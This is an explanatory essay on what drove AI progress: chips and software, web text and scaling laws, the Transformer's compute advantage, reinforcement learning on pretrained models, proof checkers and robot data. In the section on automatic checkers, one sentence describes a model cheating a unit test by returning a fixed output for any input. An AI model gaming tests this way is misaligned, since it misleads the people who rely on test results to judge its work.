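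In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a loop in which nobody uses unfamiliar hardware because software doesn't support it, and nobody writes the software because the hardware has no users. They also present the opposing view, which they associate with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that the methods best able to use more compute eventually win. On that view, neural networks earned their position, and concentrating on one kind of chip speeds up everybody's work.

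The history of neural networks partly supports both views. Poor tools did not stop LeCun and Krizhevsky, who wrote their own because they believed in a then-unpopular method. But both were unusually skilled programmers, and nobody knows how many researchers gave up on other methods because they lacked that skill.

### AI coding agents

Since 2025, AI systems that write and test code on their own have made moving to a new chip much less work. In *KernelEvolve* (2025), engineers at Meta report that agents produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip they tried, and cut development time from weeks to hours. The kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast on Meta's production workloads. Some were for Meta's own chips, which the underlying language models had not seen in training.

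Agents in *KForge* (2026) wrote kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple hardware, including an Intel card with no comparable hand-tuned code to start from. Agents in *MaxKernel* (2026) made a set of standard TPU tasks run 1.62 times as fast on average.

Anthropic reports an even larger saving. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, the company said its model cut the work of adapting to an AMD chip from as much as 12 months to about three days. The three days covered one stage of running one model, prompt processing, so the two figures may not measure the same job. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU*, traces the figures to a slide that Anthropic showed investors before its stock market listing.

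The start-up Infinity says its agents rebuilt software similar to CUDA for another company's chip in ten hours (凤凰网科技, 2026, *英伟达护城河告急*). Another founder quoted in the article, Xu Bing, says people must still check and optimise such code. Nvidia also uses agents to develop CUDA faster, so its rivals may not catch up even as code becomes easier to move to other chips.

Agents can fill gaps in a chip's software, but they can't add abilities that the chip lacks. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) used agents to write PyTorch operations for Meta's MTIA chip. It began with 629 operations but dropped 61, partly because the chip cannot handle complex numbers.

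All these projects moved established operations, which have a correct answer to test against. An agent could test a kernel for a new idea similarly, by comparing it with a slow but simple version on a CPU. Agents therefore now make it possible to test Hooker's argument more directly. If they wrote fast kernels for capsule networks and the networks still did badly on ImageNet with plenty of compute, hardware would no longer be a good explanation for their poor results.

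### Why tools are hard to use in a forecast

Forecasters can extend the long record of prices per unit of compute to estimate when a given amount will be affordable, but software has no comparable unit. Popularity is a poor substitute, since CUDA's downloads were falling in the years just before AlexNet. The pass rates that Mince's team measured are more useful, but nobody has tracked them for long, and it is unclear what level would be enough. One missing function can stop a project that needs it, while a project that uses only common operations may be unaffected even if 40 per cent of functions fail.

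Software tools can also appear with less warning than chips. A chip takes years to develop, but one programmer can write a missing tool in months, and an agent may now need only hours. But a useful tool can then go unused for decades. In 1995, 17 years before AlexNet, a forecaster could have correctly concluded that the software for neural networks existed. SN was already seven years old, and automatic differentiation was older still.

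## Internet text and the Transformer

The text for training language models also existed years before any model could make full use of it, and the idea of predicting the next word is much older than both. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, produced imitation English by hand. He picked a word from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word that followed it. He then repeated the search with the new word. Each neighbouring pair of words in the result was plausible, but the whole made no sense. Shannon noted that choosing each word based on the previous two would take enormous labour.

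A program that predicts words by counting what came next in the past needs a great deal of text, because the number of possible word sequences grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. Most of these are nonsense, but there are so many sensible ones that a small collection of text contains hardly any of them.

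People don't need to label internet text before a model can learn from it, because the word the model should predict is the next one in the text. They did have to check what each ImageNet photograph showed.

### Banko and Brill's billion words

Researchers were slow to use the text they had. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, set out to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Before looking for a better learning method, they tried giving existing methods far more text. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". As in next-word prediction, well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Earlier studies of this task had used less than a million words for training. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government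 transcripts and literature, and tested the methods on a million words of the Wall Street Journal.

The extra text changed which method was best. One program looked only at the word before and the word after the gap, and chose whichever option it had seen most often between those neighbours. Banko and Brill reported in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that this program was among the best with a million words of training text and the worst with a billion. The amount of text also mattered more than the choice of method. With 10 million words, the same simple program beat every other method trained on one million.

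Every program that Banko and Brill could run on the full billion words was still improving at that size, and each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. When they first plotted one method's accuracy from 100,000 to a million words on a linear axis, it seemed to be levelling off. It would have looked that way at any scale, because each further gain takes ten times as much text as the last.

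More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words, and judged that 57 per cent came from words the program had not seen in training, which more text might fix. Another 42 per cent came from sentences in which the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer, so the program needed a better way of representing the sentence. Letting several programs vote, a well-known technique, improved accuracy with very little training text, but made almost no difference beyond a million words and reduced accuracy with the largest amounts.

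Earlier studies had used little text even though much more was available. By some estimates, the web already had more than 500 billion readily accessible words. Yet the average amount of training text in papers at the field's Workshop on Very Large Corpora had hardly changed between 1995 and 2000. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text.

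### From Google's word counts to GPT-3

Google soon had a thousand times as much text as Banko and Brill. In 2006, Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* offered other researchers the company's counts of word sequences from a trillion words of public web pages.

Such counts were used in translation. Translation programs of the time combined two models. The first estimated how well an English sentence matched the foreign one, and learned from texts available in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. The second estimated how likely the sentence was as English, and could learn from any English text. Translated texts were scarce, but the web supplied almost unlimited material for the second model. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained such models on up to two trillion tokens.

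A patent application by the same group, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), describes the method. The model estimates the chance of each word from how often it followed the few words before it in the training text, then multiplies these chances together. When a sequence never occurs in that text, the model drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies its score by a penalty. For example, if "sofa" never follows "sat on the green" but follows "on the green" once in every 100 cases, a penalty of 0.4 gives it a score of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. In 2007 the group called this method Stupid Backoff and found that its quality approached that of a much more refined method as the amount of text grew.

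More text hardly helps a model that counts five-word sequences to connect a pronoun with a name two sentences earlier. Counting longer sequences does not help much either, because almost every long sequence is new. A neural network avoids this problem by turning each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that behave similarly, so that it can apply what it learned about "sofa" to "armchair". Learning those lists also takes data. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, showed how neural networks compared with a phrase-based method, which assembles translations from short phrases, when translating from English to Spanish. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. With 0.4 million words of translated text, the neural network scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural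 network pulled ahead at about 15 million words, and with 386 million it scored 31.1 against 28.6. When the phrase-based system also had a large language model, the neural network beat it only in the two tests with the most translated text.

OpenAI applied neural networks to web text on a larger scale with GPT-2 in 2019. The model needed about 40 gigabytes of good text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, was big enough but full of poor material, and paying people to select pages would have been expensive. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI instead collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links from posts with a score of at least three. Reddit's users had in effect done for free the kind of sorting that Li's team paid Mechanical Turk workers to do. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu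 and colleagues, reported that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems at answering questions about a passage, without using the more than 127,000 training examples made for that task.

OpenAI used Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020. It reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, partly with a program that favoured pages resembling WebText, the collection used to train GPT-2.

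| Year | Project | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Banko and Brill's word-choice programs | 1 billion words |
| 2007 | Google's translation models | Up to 2 trillion tokens |
| 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 40 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 300 billion tokens |
| 2022 | Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 1.4 trillion tokens |

In 2007, Google was counting words in two trillion tokens of text, more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla 15 years later. Counting takes only a few operations per word, so the computers of the time could handle it. Training a network of GPT-2's size on that much text would have taken about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. The GTX 280, the 2008 graphics card that Raina and Ng's group used, would have needed about 600 years at its top speed to do this. By 2007, text was no longer the limiting input, and a forecaster who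 tracked only text would have expected capable language models more than ten years too early.

### What the Transformer changed

Researchers also lacked a network that could use GPUs efficiently on long texts. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, processes one token at a time. It stores a summary of the tokens so far as a list of numbers, and calculates a new summary from the old one and the next token. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps, and no step can start until the previous one has finished. Each step is a small calculation that leaves much of a GPU idle. Researchers could use more of the GPU by processing many passages in parallel, but each passage still took 1,000 steps, one after another.

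Eight researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, lets each token use information directly from every earlier one. The network calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token available to it, to get a score for each. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. If the only two tokens available had scores of 2 and 0, their shares would be 88 and 12 per cent.

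During training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can do this for all 1,000 tokens at once, hiding later tokens so that the network can't copy the answer. The work becomes a few large matrix multiplications per layer, which GPUs do very well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of steps that must happen in order no longer grows with the length of the text.

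The Transformer needs extra arithmetic on long texts. A passage of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and one of 2,000 tokens has about two million. The Transformer also loses the advantage of parallel processing when it generates text, because each new token depends on the one before. Its main benefit is that developers can train it on far more text in the same time.

### Dividing compute between size and text

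Once developers could train large networks on web text, they had to decide how much of their compute to spend on a larger network and how much on more text. The formula that Hoffmann's group fitted in 2022, often called the Chinchilla formula, answers this question. With the published constants, the loss L of a model with N weights and D training tokens is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

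For a model with a billion weights and a billion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / 1,148 + 410.7 / 331 = 1.69 + 0.354 + 1.240 = 3.284

The last term is much larger than the middle one, the only other term a developer can reduce, so this model is limited more by its text than by its size. Increasing the weights a hundredfold reduces the middle term to 0.074 and the loss from 3.284 to 3.004. Increasing the text a hundredfold reduces the last term to 0.342 and the loss to 2.386. Both changes require the same training compute, which is about 6 × N × D. At the original loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The larger model reduces this number to 20, and the extra text reduces it to 11.

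In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the constants from the data in the original paper's charts, because the published values did not fit those data well. Their version is:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

| Model | Training compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.28 | 3.24 |
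| 100 times the weights | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 100 times the text | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.39 | 2.37 |
| 10 times the weights and 10 times the text | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.50 | 2.44 |

The re-estimation changes the losses only slightly here, but the result depends on the starting point. Under the published constants, the two terms are almost equal at a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and another hundredfold increase in weights would lower the loss slightly more than the same increase in text.

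Kaplan's group had advised spending most extra compute on larger models. Later researchers traced this advice partly to the small size of the models in the experiments and the decision to leave out the weights that represent individual words. Correcting it saved a moderate amount of compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the saving at a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time, and Gundlach's group estimated a factor of 3.7 for 2023. Both groups assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, so their estimates are not independent.

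### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

These savings are examples of a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain from all improvements in training language models. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula, in which each weight and each token becomes more useful every year, to 231 published results on standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times.

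Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and pointed out that no pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time is also very wide, at about 5 to 14 months, which implies a total gain over nine years of anywhere from 200-fold to three-million-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements had produced the gain. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

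| Newer component | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A newer procedure for adjusting the weights | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer function inside the units | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Less than 1.05 times |

Multiplying the measured effects, including the change from the LSTM to an early Transformer, would give a gain of 21.7 times, but the modern Transformer's actual gain over the LSTM was only 7.9 times. Improvements overlap, so multiplying the results of separate tests exaggerates the combined gain. Even with estimates from other research for improvements that Gundlach's group did not test, such as better datasets, the total gain in small models was less than 100 times, far below 22,000.

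#### An advantage that grows with compute

The group attributes most of the difference to the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Across networks of many sizes, it found that the reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. Each time a Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much (10^(0.093/0.067)) to cut the reducible loss by the same factor. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. A Transformer with its later refinements removed had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern version's.

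The fitted curves meet at around 10¹³ FLOP when extended downwards, which suggests that the Transformer would have no advantage at that scale. That is well below the range the group fitted, but other researchers have found that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale in speech recognition.

At the compute levels of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the group's reconstruction looks like this:

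| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan's group advised | 352 times |
| Dividing compute between weights and text as Hoffmann's group advised | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements in the reconstruction | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, and the move to the Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000 but well inside the range that Ho's interval allows.

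These estimates depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the scaling tests had 29 million weights and were trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of text, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per model. The 2023 compute figure is about 65,000 times higher. When the group made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them.

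Other features of the tests probably understate the Transformer's advantage. The group used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may benefit more than LSTMs from long ones. The group also measured training in FLOP rather than hours, so the gains in the table don't include the time saved by parallel processing, which keeps a GPU busier and completes the same number of FLOP sooner.

#### Other estimates of the same idea

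Sanderson and colleagues also divide improvements into those that depend on large compute and those that help at any scale. They put the Transformer in the first group and estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times, using the training compute its inventors reported in 2017. At least one of the rival systems in that comparison was an ensemble of several networks, which takes more compute to train than a single network, so part of the gap may not come from the Transformer. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimate a gain of 61 times on a translation task.

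| Estimate | Basis | Compute level | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to published results | 10²² FLOP | 6.6 times (interval 3.2 to 28.2) |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reported training costs | About 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20 to 50 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated | Levels of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 times |

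At about 10²² FLOP, the estimates of Ho's and Gundlach's groups differ by a factor of more than 50, probably mainly because they treat scale differently. Ho's group assumed that a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every size, which leaves little room for its advantage to grow. Because models became larger every year, any extra benefit at larger scale would then show up as general progress over time. The group also tried formulas with exponents that changed over time, and these predicted the data about equally well. Published results therefore can't settle whether the advantage grows with scale, and the best evidence that it does comes from the small experiments.

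Sanderson and colleagues tested some other improvements on networks with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two methods whose benefit they expected to depend on compute made the smaller network learn less efficiently, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, and had almost no effect on the larger one, with gains of 0.96 and 0.93. This fits their classification, but the evidence is weak. They used only two sizes, and in their table the larger network reached a lower final loss with either method than without it, which by their definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Three of the methods they expected to help equally at any scale helped the smaller network more, together cutting the compute it needed by a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.8 for the larger one.

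### Judging an idea from a small experiment

Researchers therefore cannot judge the value of an idea from a small experiment. An idea like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, may look worse in such a test than it is, while one like voting, which helped Banko and Brill's programs only when text was scarce, may look better. Researchers could reject a good method because the version they can test looks no better than the old method, which supports Moravec's side of the 1976 dispute.

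A better test is to try an idea at several sizes and measure how its advantage changes. Cortes and Jackel's group did something similar with data in 1993. With a few days of experiments on eight GPUs, Gundlach's group could detect that the Transformer's advantage was growing, but could not tell whether the total gain by 2023 was nearer 500-fold or 36,000-fold.

Forecasters who extrapolate "algorithmic progress" have a related problem, because the rate depends on the method they compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of this series rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers. The gain over LSTMs keeps growing without any new invention because developers spend more on compute, and it would slow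 down if they stopped increasing their spending.

### How much text is left

More compute also requires more text, and the supply of human writing is limited. In *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, Mihai quotes the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros, who said at the 2024 Heidelberg Laureate Forum that for text "we have already run out". Efros was much more optimistic about images, video and the sense of touch for robots.

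In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as before. In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the central estimate, though some of that text was generated by other models.

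Using the rest of the text might not help much. In the Chinchilla formula, going from 36 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.03 with the published constants and 0.01 with the re-estimated ones, compared with about 0.9 for going from one billion to 100 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, because Hoffmann's group fitted the formula to far smaller models and a small drop in loss can still matter for difficult tasks.

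Developers can get more out of the supply of text by choosing it more carefully. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers claimed that their filtered dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were almost as useful as new text, but the benefit faded after that.

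Language models now write part of the training text, for example by rephrasing web pages or composing textbook-style explanations. Banko and Brill came across the main risk in 2001, when they had programs label new text and then trained on the labels that all the programs agreed on. In choosing between "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 per cent with a million correctly labelled words to 97.2 per cent when they added 100 million words labelled by the programs, but fell to 95.9 per cent when they added 500 million. A billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8 per cent. The programs had no outside check on their mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can verify an answer or run the code, and developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on such tasks to train models beyond what human text provides.

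## Reinforcement learning and robots after pretrained models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each attempt, the program receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Researchers worked out the main methods decades ago. The methods did well at games but gave poor results on many practical tasks until developers applied them to pretrained models. A pretrained model has already learned from broad data, such as web text, and later training adapts it to particular tasks. Developers needed compute, text and the Transformer to make such models. Other ideas could then build on these models, including some that had failed without them.

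### How policy-gradient learning works

In 1992 Ronald Williams, who had worked with Hinton on backpropagation, published a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. The policy-gradient methods that developers now use to train language models descend from these rules.

The policy is a network that gives a probability to each action the program could take next. The program picks actions at random according to these probabilities until the attempt ends and a reward arrives. Backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how a small change would affect the logarithm of the probability of the actions taken. Finally, the program adjusts each weight:

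change in weight = step size × (reward − baseline) × slope of ln(probability)

The baseline is usually the average reward of recent attempts. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a program with a single weight w chooses between two buttons, A and B, and only A earns a reward, of 1. It presses A with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−w), so p is 50 per cent at w = 0. When it presses A, the slope of log p with respect to w is 1 − p. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, one press of A raises w from 0 to 0.5 and p from 50 to 62 per cent. Pressing B earns no reward, so w stays the same. The average change in w per attempt is therefore p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at the start.

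If p began at one in a million, the average change would be about a millionth. In 1,000 attempts, the program would have a 99.9 per cent chance of never pressing A, and so of learning nothing. A baseline doesn't help, because when every attempt earns zero, the average reward is zero too.

Long tasks produce such tiny probabilities very easily. For a task that takes ten correct steps in a row, with a reward only at the end, the chance of success is the chance of one correct step multiplied by itself ten times:

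| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 billion billion |
| 10% | 10 billion |
| 50% | About 1,000 |
| 80% | About 9 |

At 1,000 attempts a second, a program in the first row would take about three billion years to get its first reward, while one in the last row could start learning immediately. Policy-gradient learning and a good starting model therefore each make the other more useful.

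Some tasks supply rewards even when the starting model is poor. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go starting from random play. Because it played against itself, one side won every game, so it had successes to learn from on the first day.

### Universe and later computer-using agents

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training agents to use computers. It offered more than 1,000 games, websites and other programs. An agent saw the pixels on the screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. OpenAI hoped to produce a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly, but by 2018 it had dropped Universe in favour of a collection of old video games.

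Karpathy, who worked on the web-browsing part of the project, told Patel in 2025 that it had been far too early. An agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a lot of compute without learning. He thought the project lacked a network that already had useful knowledge.

Evan Liu, Kelvin Guu and colleagues described the same difficulty in 2018 while training agents on small web tasks such as booking flights and answering emails. One mistake could ruin a whole sequence of actions, and learning stalled when the agent never found a sequence that worked. To avoid this, they used human demonstrations to limit which actions the agent tried.

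In 2023 Geunwoo Kim, Pierre Baldi and Stephen McAleer tested a language model on an extended version of Universe's browser tasks. With a handful of demonstrations per task, it did better than earlier systems that had needed tens of thousands. The model had no reinforcement learning on these tasks, so its advantage came from what it already knew, such as how to read the word "Submit" on a button and what such buttons do.

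Developers then combined pretrained models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, again worked from screen images with a virtual mouse and keyboard, but it started from GPT-4o, a model that already handled text and images. Developers usually test such agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs. People complete about 72 per cent of these tasks.

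| Date | Agent | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |

The organisers revised the test in 2025, so the later scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Compute and training methods also improved between 2016 and 2026, and nobody has rerun Universe with modern compute and no pretraining. The table of probabilities suggests that such a rerun would still fail on long tasks, because making a thousand times as many attempts helps little when success takes 100 billion billion.

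### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest public account of reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For one version, R1-Zero, the researchers gave the model problems with known answers, but no worked examples of reasoning, and rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format.

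For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The program compared each answer's reward with a baseline, the group average, and adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely. The model learned nothing about how to solve the problem from a group in which all the answers were wrong. If the model had a 15.6 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, 93 per cent of its groups would contain at least one right answer.

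That 15.6 per cent was the model's actual starting score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 71.0 per cent, and taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. The full R1 model, which also learned from selected examples, scored 79.8 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

The extra training took little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used for the base model.

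DeepSeek also tried the method on weaker models. Early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful gain on the AIME. A model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0 per cent through trial and error, but 72.6 per cent when the researchers instead trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. So the smaller model was capable of much better reasoning than trial and error had produced.

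### Whether the training adds abilities

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already had. They often compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average will almost always fail if given one attempt, but has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256.

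In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given many attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. They concluded that the training had made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

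Rulin Shao and colleagues found similar evidence the same year, when they trained a small mathematics model from the Qwen family with random rewards, which didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Random rewards can't have taught it mathematics, so most of its gain must have come from skills it already had. The effect largely disappeared in models from other families.

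The main opposing evidence came from a group at Nvidia, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied problems. It then solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. But the original had already been trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what the same training would do to an ordinary base model.

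Pass@k can also overstate what a base model knows. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 per cent chance of including the correct answer. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

Both sides could be right, because the chance of error compounds over the steps of a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 30 per cent of the time. It solves three-step problems in 2.7 per cent of attempts, often enough to learn from, but ten-step problems only once in about 170,000. If practice on the short problems raises its accuracy to 80 per cent a step, it will solve ten-step problems about once in nine attempts. The training has only made existing steps more reliable, but the model can now solve problems that were out of reach before.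 In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported controlled experiments with artificial problems that are consistent with this explanation. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the problems were slightly beyond its existing ability and pretraining had included at least a little of the relevant material.

### Automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning also needs a source of rewards. People can grade answers, but grading millions of them is slow and expensive. For programming, developers use unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct one. A test for a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. A model can sometimes pass such a test by cheating, for example by writing a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for any input.

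Mathematical proofs are harder to check because they have no single correct output. Lean, a system that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, automatically checks proofs written in its own formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. People still need to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

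DeepMind used Lean as a source of rewards for AlphaProof, which in 2024 solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into tens of millions of formal ones, and AlphaProof then trained on them. Without the language model, people would have had to write the formal problems by hand.

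Lean can also check a finished proof. In 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), they found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. Volunteers had taken about a year and a half, from December 2020 to July 2022, to put a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze into Lean. The 2026 proof also bears on the dispute about base models, because no training text contained it and so the models can't simply have recalled it. The result doesn't show how much of their skill came from pretraining, however.

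### The argument that only datasets are new

*There are no new ideas in AI*, an essay in Freethink by the AI researcher Jack Morris, names four breakthroughs: deep networks for images, language models based on the Transformer, chatbots trained on human ratings, and models that reason. Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough came when people first used a new source of data at scale. The four sources were ImageNet, the web, human judgements of good text, and tools that check answers, such as calculators and compilers.

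The pattern is real, but the fourth case fits it poorly. Compilers date from the 1950s and Lean from 2013, so neither was new in 2024. Such checkers also contain no examples, and they produce useful data only when a model sometimes gives right answers for them to approve. The new input was a model good enough to do so.

Morris also suggests that without the Transformer, researchers might have settled for LSTMs, which would have learned much the same from the web. He cites a project that spent about a year adjusting a different design until it roughly matched a Transformer trained on the same data. That supports the idea that a dataset limits what any network can learn from it. But if the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is right, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute as a Transformer by 2023, so comparable results would at least have come later.

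For the next breakthrough, Morris suggests video or data from robots. He gives no amounts or dates, so nobody can test the forecast.

### The shortage of robot data

Roboticists had already identified data as their main shortage. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compared the amount available for robots with the amount available for language models. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. A rough calculation gives a figure close to his first one, since 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, which would take nearly 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break.

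Robot data must combine video with the commands that moved the robot. The usual way to collect it is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera video and the position of every motor. A person who steers a robot for eight hours produces at most eight hours of data.

Goldberg also explains why two cheaper sources, simulation and YouTube videos, fall short. Simulations work well for walking, flying and even backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but researchers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from flat images.

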